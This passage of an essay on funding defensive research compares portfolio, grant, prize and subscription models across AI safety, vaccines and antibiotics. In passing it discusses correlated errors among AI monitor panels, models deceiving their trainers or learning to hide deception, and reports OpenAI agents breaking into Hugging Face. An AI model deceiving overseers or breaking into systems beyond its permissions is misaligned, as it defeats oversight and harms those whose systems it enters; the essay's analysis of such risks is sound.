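Making the solution ten times more valuable raises the best number of projects to fund by much less than tenfold. In practice that number is usually lower than the one in the table, because a funder backs the best proposals first and the later ones are less likely to work.

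Many cases fall between these extremes. For instance, several teams may build tests for deception in AI models, and companies may adopt only the best one. The tenth team still adds something, because its test might beat the other nine. If the values of the tests follow an exponential distribution, in which larger values become steadily rarer, the tenth team adds a tenth of the value of an average test, and the twentieth adds a twentieth. If a funder has twenty equal grants to divide between two such problems, and an average project is worth $3 million for the first and $1 million for the second, it should make fifteen grants for the first and five for the second. If very large successes are more common than this distribution allows, as the venture capital data suggest, later projects add more than this.

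Making each grant smaller pays for more attempts, but it can make each attempt weaker. Suppose a funder has $20 million and a $1 million project has a 10 percent chance of success. Twenty projects give an 88 percent chance of at least one success. If a $500,000 project has only a 4 percent chance, because the team can't afford enough computing power for a fair test, forty projects give an 80 percent chance. Ten projects at $2 million each also give 80 percent if the extra money raises each project's chance to only 15 percent. Splitting grants helps only if a project with half the money keeps more than about half its chance of success, so a funder should ask each applicant what they could do with half the money and with twice as much.

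A funder can choose the mix by starting with the strongest proposal, then asking how likely each of the others is to work if everything already chosen has failed. This favours proposals that rely on different assumptions, as it favoured the mRNA vaccine in the earlier example. It also gives a funder a reason to turn down a good proposal that repeats the approach of a better one. A funder that depends on public or donor support may also want some dependable projects, such as fixing known software flaws, which produce results while the long shots mature, as the royalties do in the megafund.

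Finally, a funder should hold back some money for projects that do well. Coefficient Giving made several grants to Baker's laboratory and increased its support for the housing campaign once the early activists proved effective. The Alignment Project may not be able to do this. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* states that the institute is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it had earlier announced a second round for that summer. The institute expects to run other academic grant programmes, but a team that finds something important with its first grant may have to look elsewhere for money to expand the work.

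## When portfolio reasoning fails

In simulations, a large fund that buys many drug projects earns its investors a good return, but a similar fund for vaccines against rare outbreaks loses almost all of its investors' money. Both funds back many projects on the assumption that most will fail. Spreading money across projects works for venture capitalists and drug investors because of six conditions that usually hold for them, and defensive work often fails to meet at least one. Sometimes the work only needs a different source of money. In other cases, adding projects does little to reduce the danger, or even increases it.

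### Successes must earn money

A charity can ignore this condition, but a funder that hopes to bring in private investors can't. *Financing Vaccines for Global Health Security* (Vu, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) simulates a version of the drug megafund that invests only in vaccines. Andrew Lo, who helped invent the megafund, is a co-author. The fund backs 141 vaccine candidates, none yet in human trials, against nine emerging diseases that had no approved vaccine. Each candidate costs $250 million and takes five years to get through the middle stage of human trials, and about 32 percent, or 45 candidates, succeed. The model then lets the fund sell these vaccines for 15 years without charging it for the final trials.

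Sales depend on outbreaks. For each disease, Vu and colleagues multiplied the yearly chance of an outbreak by the number of doses people would want during one and by the price. Most of the results are tiny, as these four examples show:

| Disease | Chance of an outbreak each year | Doses sold in an outbreak year | Price per dose | Expected sales a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lassa fever | 100 percent | 2,400,000 | $1.97 | $4,728,000 |
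| Zika | 4 percent | 6,000,000 | $5.55 | $1,332,000 |
| MERS | 40 percent | 4,000 | $46.12 | $73,800 |
| Marburg | 12 percent | 1,000 | $1.97 | $200 |

Expected sales for all nine diseases total about $7.7 million a year. In the main scenario, a successful vaccine earns $1 million a year and is worth $7.6 million on the day it is ready, after discounting later profits. The fund spends $35.25 billion to get 45 such vaccines, which are worth about $340 million together, so investors get back about 1 cent per dollar.

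The vaccine portfolio loses 99 percent over five years, or 61.1 percent a year. *The Challenging Economics of Vaccine Development in the Age of COVID-19* (2020), a summary for a wider audience by the same researchers, presents the annual figure, −61.1 percent, as the portfolio's overall return, which understates the loss. To break even, the fund would have to charge about 100 times the assumed prices.

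Diversification makes a fund's return more predictable, but it doesn't help when the expected return is a loss. When Vu and colleagues assumed that the vaccine candidates succeed or fail independently, the results varied much less from run to run, but the average loss was 60.4 percent a year, almost the same as before. A top-ten drug company that added these vaccines to its normal business would go from earning its shareholders 11.1 percent a year to losing them 8.6 percent. Even if a government promised to absorb losses of up to half the money invested, investors would lose 12.6 percent a year.

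The 2020 fund could not sell a vaccine against a pandemic on the scale of Covid-19. *Accelerating vaccine innovation for emerging infectious diseases via parallel discovery* (Barberio, Becraft and colleagues, 2022) added that possibility and improved the fund's odds in other ways. Lo took part again, with staff of the biotechnology company Strand Therapeutics. The new fund has 120 candidates, all using mRNA, the technology behind the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines. Ten target "disease X", an unknown pathogen with a 1 percent chance each year of infecting 400 million people. Doses sell for $20, a local outbreak needs 10 million doses, and the fund delays the expensive final trials until an outbreak begins.

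This fund still lost 6.0 percent a year on average over 20 years. It spent $17.7 billion, took in $7.5 billion and made money in only about one run in ten. The average return became positive only at prices above $69 a dose. Backing more candidates makes a vaccine more likely to exist but doesn't make an outbreak more likely. If disease X has a 1 percent chance of appearing each year, there is an 82 percent chance that it doesn't appear in 20 years, in which case nobody buys the vaccine.

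The public would do much better than the investors. In the model, the vaccines prevented or contained an average of 31 of 45 outbreaks and had a 66 percent chance of stopping disease X if it appeared. Twenty of the 45 were Lassa fever, which the model assumes breaks out every year, so the 31 are less varied than they may seem. Even so, a $9.5 billion subsidy would cover the fund's loss, at about $300 million per outbreak prevented or contained. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Pandemic Readiness Requires Bold Federal Financing for Vaccines*, uses the same estimate to ask Congress for $10 billion. It also writes that the portfolio approach "dramatically increases the returns on investment", which is misleading if the investors are private, since they would still lose money.

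Supporters of vaccine portfolios mostly accept that governments have to pay. In a revised version of their paper, Vu, Kaplan and colleagues (2022) again found strongly negative returns under pre-pandemic conditions, but concluded that governments could now close the gap, for example with yearly fees for access to stockpiled vaccines. A government that funds dementia research could also count its savings on care as a return, instead of relying on sales. Lo told Alzforum, a news site about Alzheimer's research, that 64 parallel projects against the disease would cost $38.4 billion and return about 16 percent a year to taxpayers over 30 years.

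Much AI safety research has no buyer and would not save its funder money, because many of the potential harms would fall on third parties (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). One exception is training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which makes it less likely to produce insults or dangerous instructions. This training also makes the model more useful, so companies pay for it themselves. Philanthropists can usually leave such work to the companies and fund research that nobody can sell.

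### Failures must be independent

Suppose a funder backs twenty projects that all assume people can detect deception by studying a model's internal workings. There is a 50 percent chance that this is true, and if it is, each project has a 20 percent chance of success. Each project then has a 10 percent chance overall. A funder who treats the projects as independent will expect an 88 percent chance of at least one success, but the real chance is 49 percent:

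0.5 × (1 − 0.8²⁰) = 0.49

A thousand more projects of the same kind could not lift it above 50 percent. Dividing the same twenty projects among different assumptions, each independent and 50 percent likely, helps a lot:

| How the funder chooses the twenty projects | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| All share one assumption | 49 percent |
| Two groups of ten, each with its own assumption | 69 percent |
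| Four groups of five | 81 percent |
| Every project has its own assumption | 88 percent |

A weak project that relies on a different assumption can be a better use of money than another good project that shares the same assumption as the rest of the portfolio. If the funder already has twenty projects that share an assumption, one more adds about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of at least one success. An unrelated project with only a 2 percent chance of working adds 1 percentage point.

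Correlation doesn't change the average number of successes, which is two in every row of the table. It therefore matters less when each success adds its own benefit, as with the teams securing different water utilities.

When many projects fail, it can be hard to tell which assumption they share. Guth (2026) reports in *The highest clinical trial failure rate for any disease in modern medicine* that researchers tested 244 compounds against Alzheimer's disease between 2002 and 2012, and regulators approved one. Many of the compounds targeted amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, but drugs aimed at other targets failed too, so the choice of amyloid may not explain the failures. *A manifesto for Alzheimer’s disease drug discovery* notes that regulators have approved three amyloid drugs since 2021 and treats them as evidence for the amyloid theory. Guth is much more critical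 of the same class of drugs. If the manifesto is right, a funder who gave up on amyloid after the first 200 failures would have made a mistake.

Teams can also fail together even if they share no theory and never meet. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested 27 programs that different people had written independently to do the same job. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because some inputs are hard for everyone.

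If a programmer and a reviewer each make mistakes in 10 percent of cases, and their mistakes are independent, both go wrong in 1 percent of cases. If instead one case in ten is hard, and each of them fails on 55 percent of the hard cases and 5 percent of the easy ones, each still fails 10 percent of the time, but they fail together in about 3 percent of cases. An automated proof tool that fails on 1 percent of the hard cases and 11 percent of the easy ones also fails 10 percent of the time, but the tool and the programmer fail together in only about half a percent of cases. Ghanem therefore recommends mixing AI reviewers with formal proofs and conventional analysis software, which cover some kinds of flaw completely differently.

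AI models that check other AI models have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models judged 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them, when independent judges would have produced fewer than one such case. A standard formula converts this overlap into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective number = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

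Nine judges whose errors have an average correlation of 0.39 are worth 2.2 independent judges, and adding more with the same correlation would never bring the number above 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten other judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Using different models helped somewhat, since their errors had an average correlation of 0.24, compared with 0.36 to 0.39 for two judges that differed only in the random starting point of their training. A company that buys ten AI monitors from ten suppliers should still not assume that it has ten independent safeguards.

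Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked whether the main methods for aligning AI systems share weaknesses. With ten methods that each fail 10 percent of the time, the chance that all ten fail is one in 10 billion if they fail independently, but 10 percent if they always fail together. They chose seven methods and seven conditions under which a method might fail, and judged which methods each condition threatens.

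Three of the cheapest methods share five of the seven weaknesses. These are training on human ratings, training on ratings by another AI, and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. All three could fail if abilities grow very fast, if a model starts deceiving its trainers early, or if judging an answer is as hard as producing it. They could also fail if training on a narrow bad task makes a model misbehave in general, or if good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations. A funder who backs all three might see each project succeed as research and still have three defences that fail in the same circumstances.

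Some combinations look much better. In Dung and Mai's table, debate (two AI systems argue before a human judge) and representation engineering (changing a model's internal signals directly) share only the last of these weaknesses. Dung and Mai suggest studying how to combine them. They also think public funders are better placed than companies to pay for methods that would make AI systems less capable or more expensive, such as Scientist AI, a proposed system that answers questions but doesn't pursue goals.

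These judgments are a starting point, as Dung and Mai say. They come from argument, not experiments, and some are inconsistent. In their table, Dung and Mai mark iterated amplification as not vulnerable to deception or collusion between AI systems, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both. They also leave out monitoring and outside testing, which probably fail for different reasons. A funder could still apply this kind of analysis to its own grants by listing the conditions under which each project would fail. Those who favour portfolios can reasonably answer that correlated failure is a reason to choose a better mix, as UK AISI tried to do by inviting proposals from eleven areas, and not a reason to stop spreading money.

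### One success must be enough

Twenty teams searching for a vaccine may need only one to succeed. Layered protection is similar because any one of several defences can stop the harm, so five independent defences that each work half the time stop 97 percent of attacks. In weakest-link protection, every defence has to hold. Five independent defences that each hold 90 percent of the time protect much less well, because all five hold only 59 percent of the time.

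In 1983, Jack Hirshleifer compared public goods that depend on the weakest contribution with those that depend on the best one. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the comparison to computer systems. In one of its examples, each resident builds a section of a city wall that is only as good as its lowest point. Nobody gains by building higher than the lowest section, so the resident with the least to gain relative to the cost sets the height for everyone. If the city instead has several walls and only the highest matters, the resident with the most to gain relative to the cost builds it and the others contribute nothing. Adding residents with varying costs makes the city less safe with one shared wall and safer with several.

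Funding a portfolio of long shots works poorly when several defences are all essential. Suppose a power company needs five new defences, and each research project has a 10 percent chance of producing the one it aims at. Fifty projects aimed at the same defence are almost certain to produce it, but the other four will still be missing. Ten projects for each defence give a 65 percent chance of producing a given defence but only a 12 percent chance of producing all five. Even with 22 projects for each, or 110 in all, the chance of producing all five is about 60 percent.

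Software security often has this structure. In the final of DARPA's 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, according to Ghanem, automated systems found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted, but an attacker who finds one of the other nine can still get in. A funder protecting a hospital's network should probably start with its weakest point, even if the fix is dull and certain to work.

Someone only has to invent a reliable test for AI deception once, but the test protects people fully only if every company with a dangerous model uses it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) warns that a single careless developer could do enormous damage to the whole industry. A funder can back many long shots to find the test, then pay for more predictable work, such as free software and technical help for the companies least likely to adopt it.

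Supporters of hits-based funding can point out that a big enough hit sometimes removes the need for every part of a defense to hold. Since smallpox was eradicated, countries no longer have to vaccinate everyone against it. But eradication was a weakest-link problem, because the disease could have spread again from any country that failed to eliminate it.

### Benefits must have room to grow

A start-up can end up worth thousands of times what its first investors paid, but the value of prevention can't exceed the loss people expect without it. A city that expects to lose $10 million a year to cyberattacks can't gain more than $10 million a year from any defence against them.

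Each success also leaves less risk for the next project to reduce. A project that halves the city's risk saves $5 million a year. A second project that halves the remaining risk saves $2.5 million, and a third saves $1.25 million. If the funder's staff assess each project as though it were the only one, they credit each with $5 million and report a total of $15 million, more than the $10 million the city expected to lose. The true total is $8.75 million. Funders can catch this mistake by adding up the reductions that all their grantees claim for one danger and comparing the sum with the baseline risk.

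When Barberio and colleagues backed 50 percent more candidates for each disease in their vaccine fund, spending rose by almost 50 percent but revenue by only about 5 percent, because a second vaccine for a disease mostly takes customers from the first. The extra candidates would be easier to justify by the outbreaks they prevent. A version of the fund with fewer candidates prevented 27 outbreaks instead of 31.

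Against a human opponent, the gains can also shrink after the project ends. Varian models a defender and an attacker who each choose how much effort to make. If protection is cheap for the defender relative to what is at stake, and attacking is expensive relative to the prize, the attacker gives up and the defender needs only enough effort to deter attacks. If the attacker has the better ratio of stakes to cost, the defender has to make the greatest possible effort and the attacker keeps attacking. A tool that looks like a success in the first case may provide only a temporary advantage in the second. Funders should therefore ask how attackers are likely to respond before they count ten years of benefits.

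For the largest dangers, such as extinction from AI, the ceiling is so high that it hardly matters. Some successes also apply to several dangers, each with its own ceiling. For example, experience with mRNA vaccines for one virus can speed up work on the next. The ceiling matters most for a narrow danger with a modest expected loss, or for one that other funders have already reduced.

### Failures must cost only the money

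An investor who buys shares in a start-up can lose only the price of the shares, but a funder of defensive work can also make the harm more likely. Suppose a funder makes twenty grants of $1 million, each with a 10 percent chance of a success worth $20 million. The expected benefit is $40 million, twice the cost. If each grant also has a 5 percent chance of doing $20 million of damage, the expected damage is $20 million, which cancels the surplus. Making many independent grants raises the chance of at least one success, but it also raises the chance that at least one does damage, which in this example is 64 percent.

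Having many funders can make the problem worse. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* applies an idea called the unilateralist's curse to AI companies. When several well-meaning groups can each take a risky action alone, the group that most underestimates the danger is the one that acts. The same could happen with grants, since one grant may be enough to get a dangerous method published. If ten funders decide independently and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly approving such a grant, the chance that at least one does is 65 percent.

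A common worry in AI safety is that research meant to make models safer also makes them more capable. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) models a safety fund whose projects overlap with work on capabilities. In one version of the model, the unwanted boost to capabilities grows in proportion to the fund's size, but the safety benefit grows more slowly, so the harm exceeds the benefit once the fund is large enough. The fund can tolerate less overlap when it has a wider safety gap to close, and more when its safety work is efficient. This result is theoretical, and nobody knows the true rates, but it suggests that funders who multiply their budgets by ten should recheck overlap that seemed harmless before.

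A project can also do harm by making people feel safer than they are. Suppose reviewers at a company catch 70 percent of dangerous outputs. The company adopts an AI monitor that catches 50 percent and, trusting it, moves the reviewers to other work. The share of dangerous outputs that get through rises from 30 to 50 percent, even though the monitor works as its makers promised.

Ghanem describes two cases of misplaced confidence. In a controlled study, people who used an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one but were more likely to think their code was secure. In the other, an AI model for finding security flaws scored 68 percent on a widely used benchmark, by a measure that combines missed flaws and false alarms. When researchers removed duplicate and mislabelled examples, its score fell to about 3 percent. A funder who judged the project by the benchmark would have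 called it a success. Dung and Mai raise a similar concern about representation engineering, which might teach a model to hide its deception better instead of removing it.

Weak rules can have this effect too. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a regulator, a company that builds a general-purpose AI system, and specialists who adapt the system for particular uses. A weak safety standard that applies only to the specialists can backfire, presumably because the company can leave more of the safety work to them. Suitable standards for both the company and the specialists lead to more safety and better performance than no regulation. Funding advocacy for a modest first rule could therefore leave things worse than having no rule.

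Defenders of portfolios can answer that refusing to fund also has a downside, since a delayed defence leaves people exposed, and that most failed research produces nothing. They are probably right about most grants, so an elaborate review of every one would waste time. It makes more sense to pick out the few that could do serious harm, such as work that reveals how to attack something or tests that companies will use to justify a release. For these, a funder can pay an outside group to look for ways the project could backfire, and agree with the researchers beforehand on what to keep private.

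### Money must arrive when danger rises

A portfolio can pass every other test and still fail because its funder runs short of money at the wrong time. AI safety depends on a small number of fortunes. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna have provided most of the $7 billion that Coefficient Giving has given away, according to Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. The foundation directed more than $1 billion in 2025, over 50 percent more than the year before, according to Berger (2026), *2025 Letter from the CEO*. By September 2026 it was on course for $2 billion across all its causes.

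Much of the new money is likely to come from shares in AI companies. Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, estimated that the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Berger told Smith that spending 10 percent of that a year would come to around $40 billion, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Only part of that money would go to safety.

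This money already pays for scrutiny of the AI companies themselves. Redwood Research, which received a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving in November 2025, helped to analyse how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) argues that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming a "derivative" of the companies' valuations, so its budget will rise and fall with their share prices. Donors whose wealth is in AI shares also have a conflict of interest, because they lose money if an investigation leads to strict limits on AI companies.

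The link between donors' budgets and AI share prices has an advantage. If AI advances quickly, the danger from AI and the value of AI companies will probably rise together, so donors will have more to give when more safety work is needed. A foundation that held only government bonds would have the same budget whether AI stalled or advanced quickly.

Portfolio reasoning fails when danger stays high while share prices fall. Cheap competing models could destroy the leading companies' profits while spreading dangerous abilities more widely. A serious accident could turn the public against AI, as Three Mile Island turned it against nuclear power, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* warns of a new "AI winter" after such a disaster. The safety budget would then shrink just as the need for it became clear. Governments might step in, but they can be slow, as they were with New Orleans's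 levees, and a research team is hard to reassemble once it has broken up.

A foundation that holds $10 billion of AI shares and spends 10 percent of its assets a year has a budget of $1 billion. If the shares fall by 60 percent, the budget drops to $400 million. If the foundation had sold half the shares earlier and bought bonds that kept their value, the budget would be $700 million. But if the shares kept rising, selling half would leave it with a smaller budget than keeping them all. A foundation can also set aside the full cost of a grant when approving it, so that a three-year project doesn't depend on next year's share price. Having more donors helps too, though less if they all own shares in the same companies. Cari Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026), a research centre on philanthropy, that donors other than her and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, provided more than $200 million, or up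 to about a fifth, of what Coefficient Giving directed in 2025.

Public funding tends to rise when a danger is visible and fall when it fades. Vu and colleagues describe how the drug company Sanofi and BARDA, the US agency that funds medical defences, stopped developing a Zika vaccine after the pattern of infections changed and a dispute arose over its price. The next outbreak may come long before anyone can restart such a programme, so it can help to have a public agency and a foundation with different sources of money back the same field.

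### Checking a portfolio

A funder can ask the questions below before approving a set of grants. If the answer to any of them is "no", the usual argument for spreading money needs correcting, though the grants may still be worth approving.

| Condition | Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Successes earn money | Will someone pay enough for the successes to cover the failures? | Use public or charitable money, or find a buyer in advance |
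| Failures are independent | If the most common assumption is false, could some projects still work? | Replace similar projects with ones that rely on something else |
| One success is enough | Would a single success protect everyone it needs to? | Pay for the weakest defence first, and for adoption |
| Benefits can grow | Is the total reduction that grantees claim smaller than the baseline risk? | Recalculate the benefits together, and consider other dangers |
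| Failures cost only the money | Is wasted money the worst plausible result of each project? | Get an outside review, restrict publication or reject the project |
| Money arrives when danger rises | Could the funder keep paying if AI shares fell by 60 percent? | Sell some shares, set money aside and find different donors |

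## Choosing how to pay

Once funders of defensive work have chosen their projects, they have to decide what will trigger payment. They can't pay for each harm that doesn't happen, because nobody can count those harms. A town that wants fewer fires has the same problem, so it might pay a contractor when every school has working sprinklers. Any such condition will match safety imperfectly, and the choice of condition also determines who loses money when a project fails.

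With *push funding*, the funder pays for the effort in advance and bears the loss if the work fails. With *pull funding*, the funder pays for a result once it exists, so the team or its investors bear that loss.

### Grants and contracts

A grant pays for work, so nobody has to prove that the work prevented anything. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far went to Resolution, a nonprofit led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving that started in June 2026 and announced the grant in July. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base amount, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs.

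Both conditions concern Resolution's ability to spend the money, and neither requires it to make any AI system safer. That is sensible because Resolution plans either to make progress on alignment or to find evidence of why the problem is hard, and a funder that paid only for progress would give the researchers a reason to play down the obstacles. The conditions also protect Coefficient Giving if hiring goes badly, since it could then spend nearly a third of the money elsewhere. But a team that gets more money when it grows has a reason to grow quickly. An outside review of the early research would be a useful extra condition, as long as a well-documented negative result could pass it.

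Push funding can also be fast. Resolution had its grant six weeks after the first conversation. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after first talking to him. He is setting up an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. A typical Coefficient Giving grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. This means fewer people look for mistakes, which matters more when the grant is large. Coefficient Giving will also be Resolution's only funder at first, so until Resolution finds others, it could close if the foundation changes its mind.

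The Alignment Project, whose selection process favoured variety, pays much more cautiously. Its first grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to UK AISI. Under UK AISI's *How to apply* (2025), it pays monthly in arrears, after the team has reported on its milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. A team with £450,000 over 18 months would have to find the first £25,000 or more itself. A university can do this easily, but a new nonprofit may not be able to. Monthly reports show whether a team is working as planned, which catches neglect and fraud, but they reveal little about whether the idea is any good.

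The project also shows how public money can attract other money. It opened in 2025 with £15 million, according to *Call for alignment, control, & interp startup proposals*. By February 2026, after OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined, it had £27 million, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Researchers can reach public agencies, companies and charities with one application, but they may face several sets of terms, because UK AISI does not negotiate its agreement and the other backers can issue different ones.

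The AI Safety Fund is a smaller joint effort, and its history shows that a pooled fund can lose its manager. The companies behind it, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, chose a separate organisation, the Meridian Institute, to manage it. In June 2025 the institute announced that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the same four companies, then took over the fund. The Forum later announced grants totalling more than $5 million to 11 teams, chosen from over 100 proposals. One of them, Apollo Research, is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme against their users.

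Some of these teams test the kinds of models that the companies sell, so it matters who decides whether to renew their funding. The Forum may well run the fund fairly, but an independent manager gave researchers more protection if they found something embarrassing to the companies. Companies that set up such a fund should name an independent successor to the manager in the original agreement.

### Prizes

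A prize is usually no cheaper than a set of grants, even though it pays out only for success and most of the grants fail. Suppose twenty teams could each try to build a test for deception in AI models, at a cost of $1 million and with an independent 10 percent chance of success. Grants to all twenty cost $20 million and give an 88 percent chance of at least one success. If the funder instead offers a single prize, and draws lots when several teams succeed, each team has about a 4.4 percent chance of winning. A team that wants to break even will enter only if the prize is at least $22.8 million. The funder pays this 88 percent of the time, so the prize also costs $20 million on average. Investors usually want extra for taking the risk, which would make the prize more expensive.

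With a prize, the funder doesn't have to guess which teams are good. A team that knows its idea is weak will stay away, and an unknown team with a good idea can win. But entrants need $1 million before they start, which rules out most academics and small nonprofits.

A prize for defensive work also needs a test that doesn't depend on the harm happening. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the organisers planted flaws in software so they could count how many each system found. For AI deception, an outside group could train some models to deceive and pay the first team whose test catches enough of them without flagging honest ones. The planted cases have to resemble the real danger, or the prize will go to a tool that works only in the competition.

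Small payments can work for small results. The think tank IFP pays an author $10,000 when it publishes their project plan, and $1,000 for an idea that someone else develops. Publication is easy to verify, but it is only an early step toward preventing harm. IFP accepts only projects that markets won't build by default or won't build quickly enough. This is a good condition for any prize because it avoids rewarding work that customers would have paid for.

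### Promises to buy

In an advance purchase commitment, a buyer promises to pay for a product before anyone has made it. The American government did this for Covid-19 vaccines, so companies could build factories while trials were still running. Demand for those vaccines was already certain, but when a disease hasn't broken out, a company can rely only on the buyer's promise.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the government make two promises for new vaccines. It would buy large quantities if an outbreak happens, and it would buy some finished vaccines to store in the United States. The first promise pays nothing in years without an outbreak, which is why the vaccine funds described earlier lost money. The second is much more useful to a developer because it pays for finished vaccines whether or not anyone falls ill.

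The Federation would also pay developers at earlier milestones, for example when a candidate protects animals from the disease and again during human trials. At one stage, only the first two of three candidates to complete small trials would get more money. Milestone payments reduce how much a company has to risk and let the funder stop paying for candidates that fail. But companies racing for a place in the next stage could rush their trials, so the funder would need to check the quality of the trials as well as their completion dates.

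Buying a stockpile once isn't enough, because vaccines expire. The Federation describes how the American government, while investing in a longer-lasting monkeypox vaccine, failed to replace its old doses as they expired. When monkeypox spread in 2022, 300,000 doses were in a facility in Denmark and reached the United States slowly and unevenly. Because a government can't know when it will need doses, it has to pay to keep them ready as well as to have them delivered.

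### Paying for availability

Subscriptions do this by charging the buyer a fixed yearly fee for access to a product, however much it uses. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) tried this first with antibiotics. Bacteria become resistant to widely used antibiotics, so doctors should save a new one for infections that older ones can't treat. A company that develops a valuable new antibiotic can therefore expect to sell very little of it.

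In 2022 the NHS in England agreed to pay up to £10 million a year for each of two antibiotics, Shionogi's cefiderocol and Pfizer's ceftazidime-avibactam, according to *Designing eligibility and evaluation criteria for antibacterial pull incentives*. For this pilot, NHS England (2020) told companies that the payment would be the same however much or little doctors used the drug.

To set the fee, a committee estimated what each drug was worth to the NHS over 20 years and decided what share of that value to pay in the first ten, roughly the period before cheap copies arrive. *Missing Pieces of the Puzzle to Address Market Failures for Antibiotics* reports that ordinary new drugs deliver about 59 percent of their value in that period, and that the committee chose at least 60 percent. A drug worth £120 million over 20 years would earn at least £72 million in the first ten, or £7.2 million a year.

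The committee also counted benefits to people who never take the drug. *Recent advances in addressing the market failure of new antimicrobials* sorts these into five kinds. A new antibiotic can stop an infection from spreading, make surgery and chemotherapy safer, let doctors avoid drugs that kill many kinds of bacteria, add variety to the available treatments, and be ready in case resistance suddenly gets worse. The last benefit, called insurance value, is the closest to other defensive work and the hardest to estimate.

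The NHS has since replaced these estimates with a points system for a larger scheme. The steps below follow NHS England's *Antimicrobial products subscription model*.

1. NHS England advertises the contracts. A company can apply if British regulators have licensed its drug since the last round, or if it expects a licence soon, for example within 12 months.
2. A panel checks that the drug works against bacteria on the World Health Organization's priority list. The company must also accept the contract terms and meet environmental standards for its factories.
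3. NHS England, advised by clinical experts, confirms which patients and infections the assessment will cover, and the company submits its evidence.
4. Experts convened by NICE, the body that assesses medicines for the NHS, score the drug. They use 17 criteria, with the most weight on effectiveness and unmet need, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Expanded 'subscription model' for new antibiotics to be funded with £100m* (2024).
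5. The score sets the yearly fee for England. A score of at least 80 percent of the maximum earns £20 million, 70 to 79 percent earns £15 million, 60 to 69 percent earns £10 million and 50 to 59 percent earns £5 million. A drug that scores below 50 percent gets no contract.
6. The contract lasts three years. The NHS can extend it up to a total of 15 years, move the drug to a different fee or end the contract if the drug is no longer worth it.

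To earn the fee, the company has to guarantee supply and help prevent overuse. It can't, for example, pay its sales staff according to how much of the antibiotic they sell. The NHS can check these things every year, even if no patient needs the drug.

The points system is simpler than estimating a drug's value over 20 years, but a small difference in score can change the fee a lot. A drug scoring 80 percent instead of 79 earns £5 million more a year, or £75 million over 15 years, so companies have a strong reason to fight over single points. A fee that rose gradually with the score would avoid this.

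The scheme has also been slow. NHS England expected the process to take six to eight months. It invited bids in August 2024 and planned to start contracts in March 2026. In June 2026 a minister told Parliament that awards were likely in November and that contracts would start in early 2027, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Antimicrobials* (2026). A small company could run out of money in the roughly two and a half years between invitation and contract.

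One country's fees are also too small to pay for developing a drug. England's budget is £100 million a year, enough for five drugs at the top fee, and a company can earn at most £300 million from England over 15 years. The industry's trade association told The Pharmaceutical Journal that other countries need to offer something similar. According to the German Center for Infection Research's *EU pharmaceutical reform adopted* (2026), the European Union took a step towards this on 25 November 2026 with a law that lets member states subscribe to antibiotics together. The law also creates a voucher that lets the maker of a priority antibiotic keep competitors away from another of its medicines for longer. The patients and health systems that buy the other medicine pay for the voucher, and its value depends on how well that medicine sells, not on how useful the antibiotic is. A subscription is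 a more honest way to pay, but governments have to find the money in their budgets.

A fixed fee can discourage supply in an emergency, because each extra pack costs the company money and earns it nothing. *Policy options for sustainable access to off-patent antibiotics in Europe* lists makers' failure to send enough of a drug where patients need it among the risks that contracts have to cover. Sweden combines payment for each use with a guaranteed minimum for the year, and adds a bonus if sales are unexpectedly high, according to *Overcoming challenges in the economic evaluation of interventions to optimise antibiotic use*. The bonus helps supply in a bad year, though it also gives the company some reason to sell more.

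The same idea could pay for vaccines, as Vu and colleagues suggested. In their earlier simulation, each successful vaccine cost the fund about $783 million. If investors value future income as the simulation assumed, a fee of about $103 million a year for 15 years would cover this cost, but not final trials or any profit. Fees for all 45 of the fund's vaccines would total about $4.6 billion a year. No government should pay $103 million a year for a vaccine against a disease as rare as Marburg unless it thinks the disease could spread far more widely than it has. A government can determine which vaccines justify such a fee by estimating the loss each would prevent.

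### Working out a yearly fee

Suppose a government wants a company to keep a vaccine ready for a disease that has a 2 percent chance of breaking out each year. An outbreak would cost $10 billion, and a vaccine ready on the first day would prevent 40 percent of the loss. The government thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the doses would arrive on time and work.

| Step | Calculation | Value each year |
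|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the vaccine | 2 percent of $10 billion | $200 million |
| Loss avoided if the vaccine is ready and works | 40 percent of $200 million | $80 million |
| Allowing for late or faulty doses | 90 percent of $80 million | $72 million |

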